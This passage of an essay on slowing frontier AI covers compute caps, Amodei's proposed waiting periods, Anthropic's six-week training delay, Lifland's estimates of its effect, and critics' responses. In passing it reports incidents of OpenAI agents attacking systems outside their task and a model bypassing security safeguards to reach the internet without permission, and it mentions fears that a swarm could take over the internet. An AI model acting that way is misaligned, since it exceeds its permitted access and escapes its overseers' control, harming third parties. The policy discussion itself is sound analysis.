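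If the United States alone adopted the cap, its rivals could also overtake it. Under an American cap of 10^25 FLOP, Chinese developers could train larger models immediately. Overtaking would take longer under a higher cap, and longer still if export controls kept China short of chips. Horinger is too small to go far beyond 10^27 FLOP in a reasonable time, but China has more chips elsewhere, since Horinger had used only about 11% of the most common Huawei AI chips sold by March 2026.

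### Amodei's case for slowing down

In the summer of 2026, the labs began to ask publicly for the ability to slow frontier AI deliberately. Staff at several of them signed an open letter calling for this. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei and several of the company's other founders signed it, as Mowshowitz describes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that labs should now improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at helping to build its successors. His second was the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and potentially cause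 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks researchers could make good use of more time because they can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said this did not mean halting training.

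In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei again rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. This leaves the decision with Anthropic, although the essay also calls for laws that would take part of it away from the company.

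Amodei's most specific proposal is a legal waiting period. A lab that develops a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait considerably. He wants the rule to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement. The rule wouldn't limit training compute, so a lab could train a model with 10^28 FLOP and then wait.

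Amodei also wants the government to have a clearly defined procedure for blocking the training or internal use of a model whose risk is unacceptable. This could stop a training run, as a compute cap would, but officials would have to judge the danger in each case. A cap would not require that judgment, but it would stop well-protected and recklessly developed models alike.

### A six-week delay

Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

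The AI Futures Project expects a far smaller effect on the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He attributes the small effect mainly to Anthropic delaying one training run but not its research, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

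If algorithmic efficiency improves between threefold and tenfold a year, it improves by 13% to 30% in six weeks. A run that starts in January can use those improvements, so it should produce a better model than the same compute would have produced in November. Anthropic can also use the chips for experiments during the delay. Its security staff get six more weeks before they have to protect a new model, which may be useful even if frontier progress hardly slows.

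Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the rapid phase of AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

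These are medians of very wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. If it covered only major releases, a lab could improve its models in many small steps and rarely have to wait. Even so, the comparison suggests that limiting what a lab does with a new model can matter more than briefly delaying the training of the next one.

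Lifland welcomes both measures but disagrees with Amodei about the larger plan. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and that the United States isn't far enough ahead of China to take that long on its own. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, such as Plan A or MIRI's draft agreement. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. In the meantime, he would rather cap the compute labs spend on AI research than block models one at a time.

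### The responses of OpenAI, Musk and the critics

OpenAI had already delayed a training run of its own. In September, it held back its most powerful models after one bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz reports that the limits would change over time. Their proposal is closer to a cap than Amodei's waiting period because it would restrict how capable AI may become, and not only how quickly it advances. But like other limits on capability, it would be harder to apply before training than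 a limit on FLOP.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Elon Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But by November, his company SpaceX had raised its building goal for 2027 from 10 to about 13 gigawatts. This is compatible with his response, since SpaceX could rent out the chips or use them to run existing models. Still, a company that expected a low cap on training would have less reason to build so much so quickly.

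Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. A slower race could help the leader keep its position. That is a good reason for public authorities to set the limits, though it doesn't show that the limits are unnecessary.

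The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei's offer amounts to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow after AI starts to improve itself rapidly, so waiting periods of 14 days each would add up to 84 days.

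In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of Amodei's legal proposals, including that federal law should let states adopt stricter rules. He objects to the idea behind Anthropic's strategy, that a leading lab can get its competitors to adopt better safety practices. Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work, and its progress pushes the others to move faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes the company's record justifies the approach.

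A binding cap would change that calculation, because no lab could gain a lead by training a larger model than the law allows. Amodei describes a race in which a six-week delay is a serious sacrifice. If every lab had to stop at the same level, the first to stop would lose much less.
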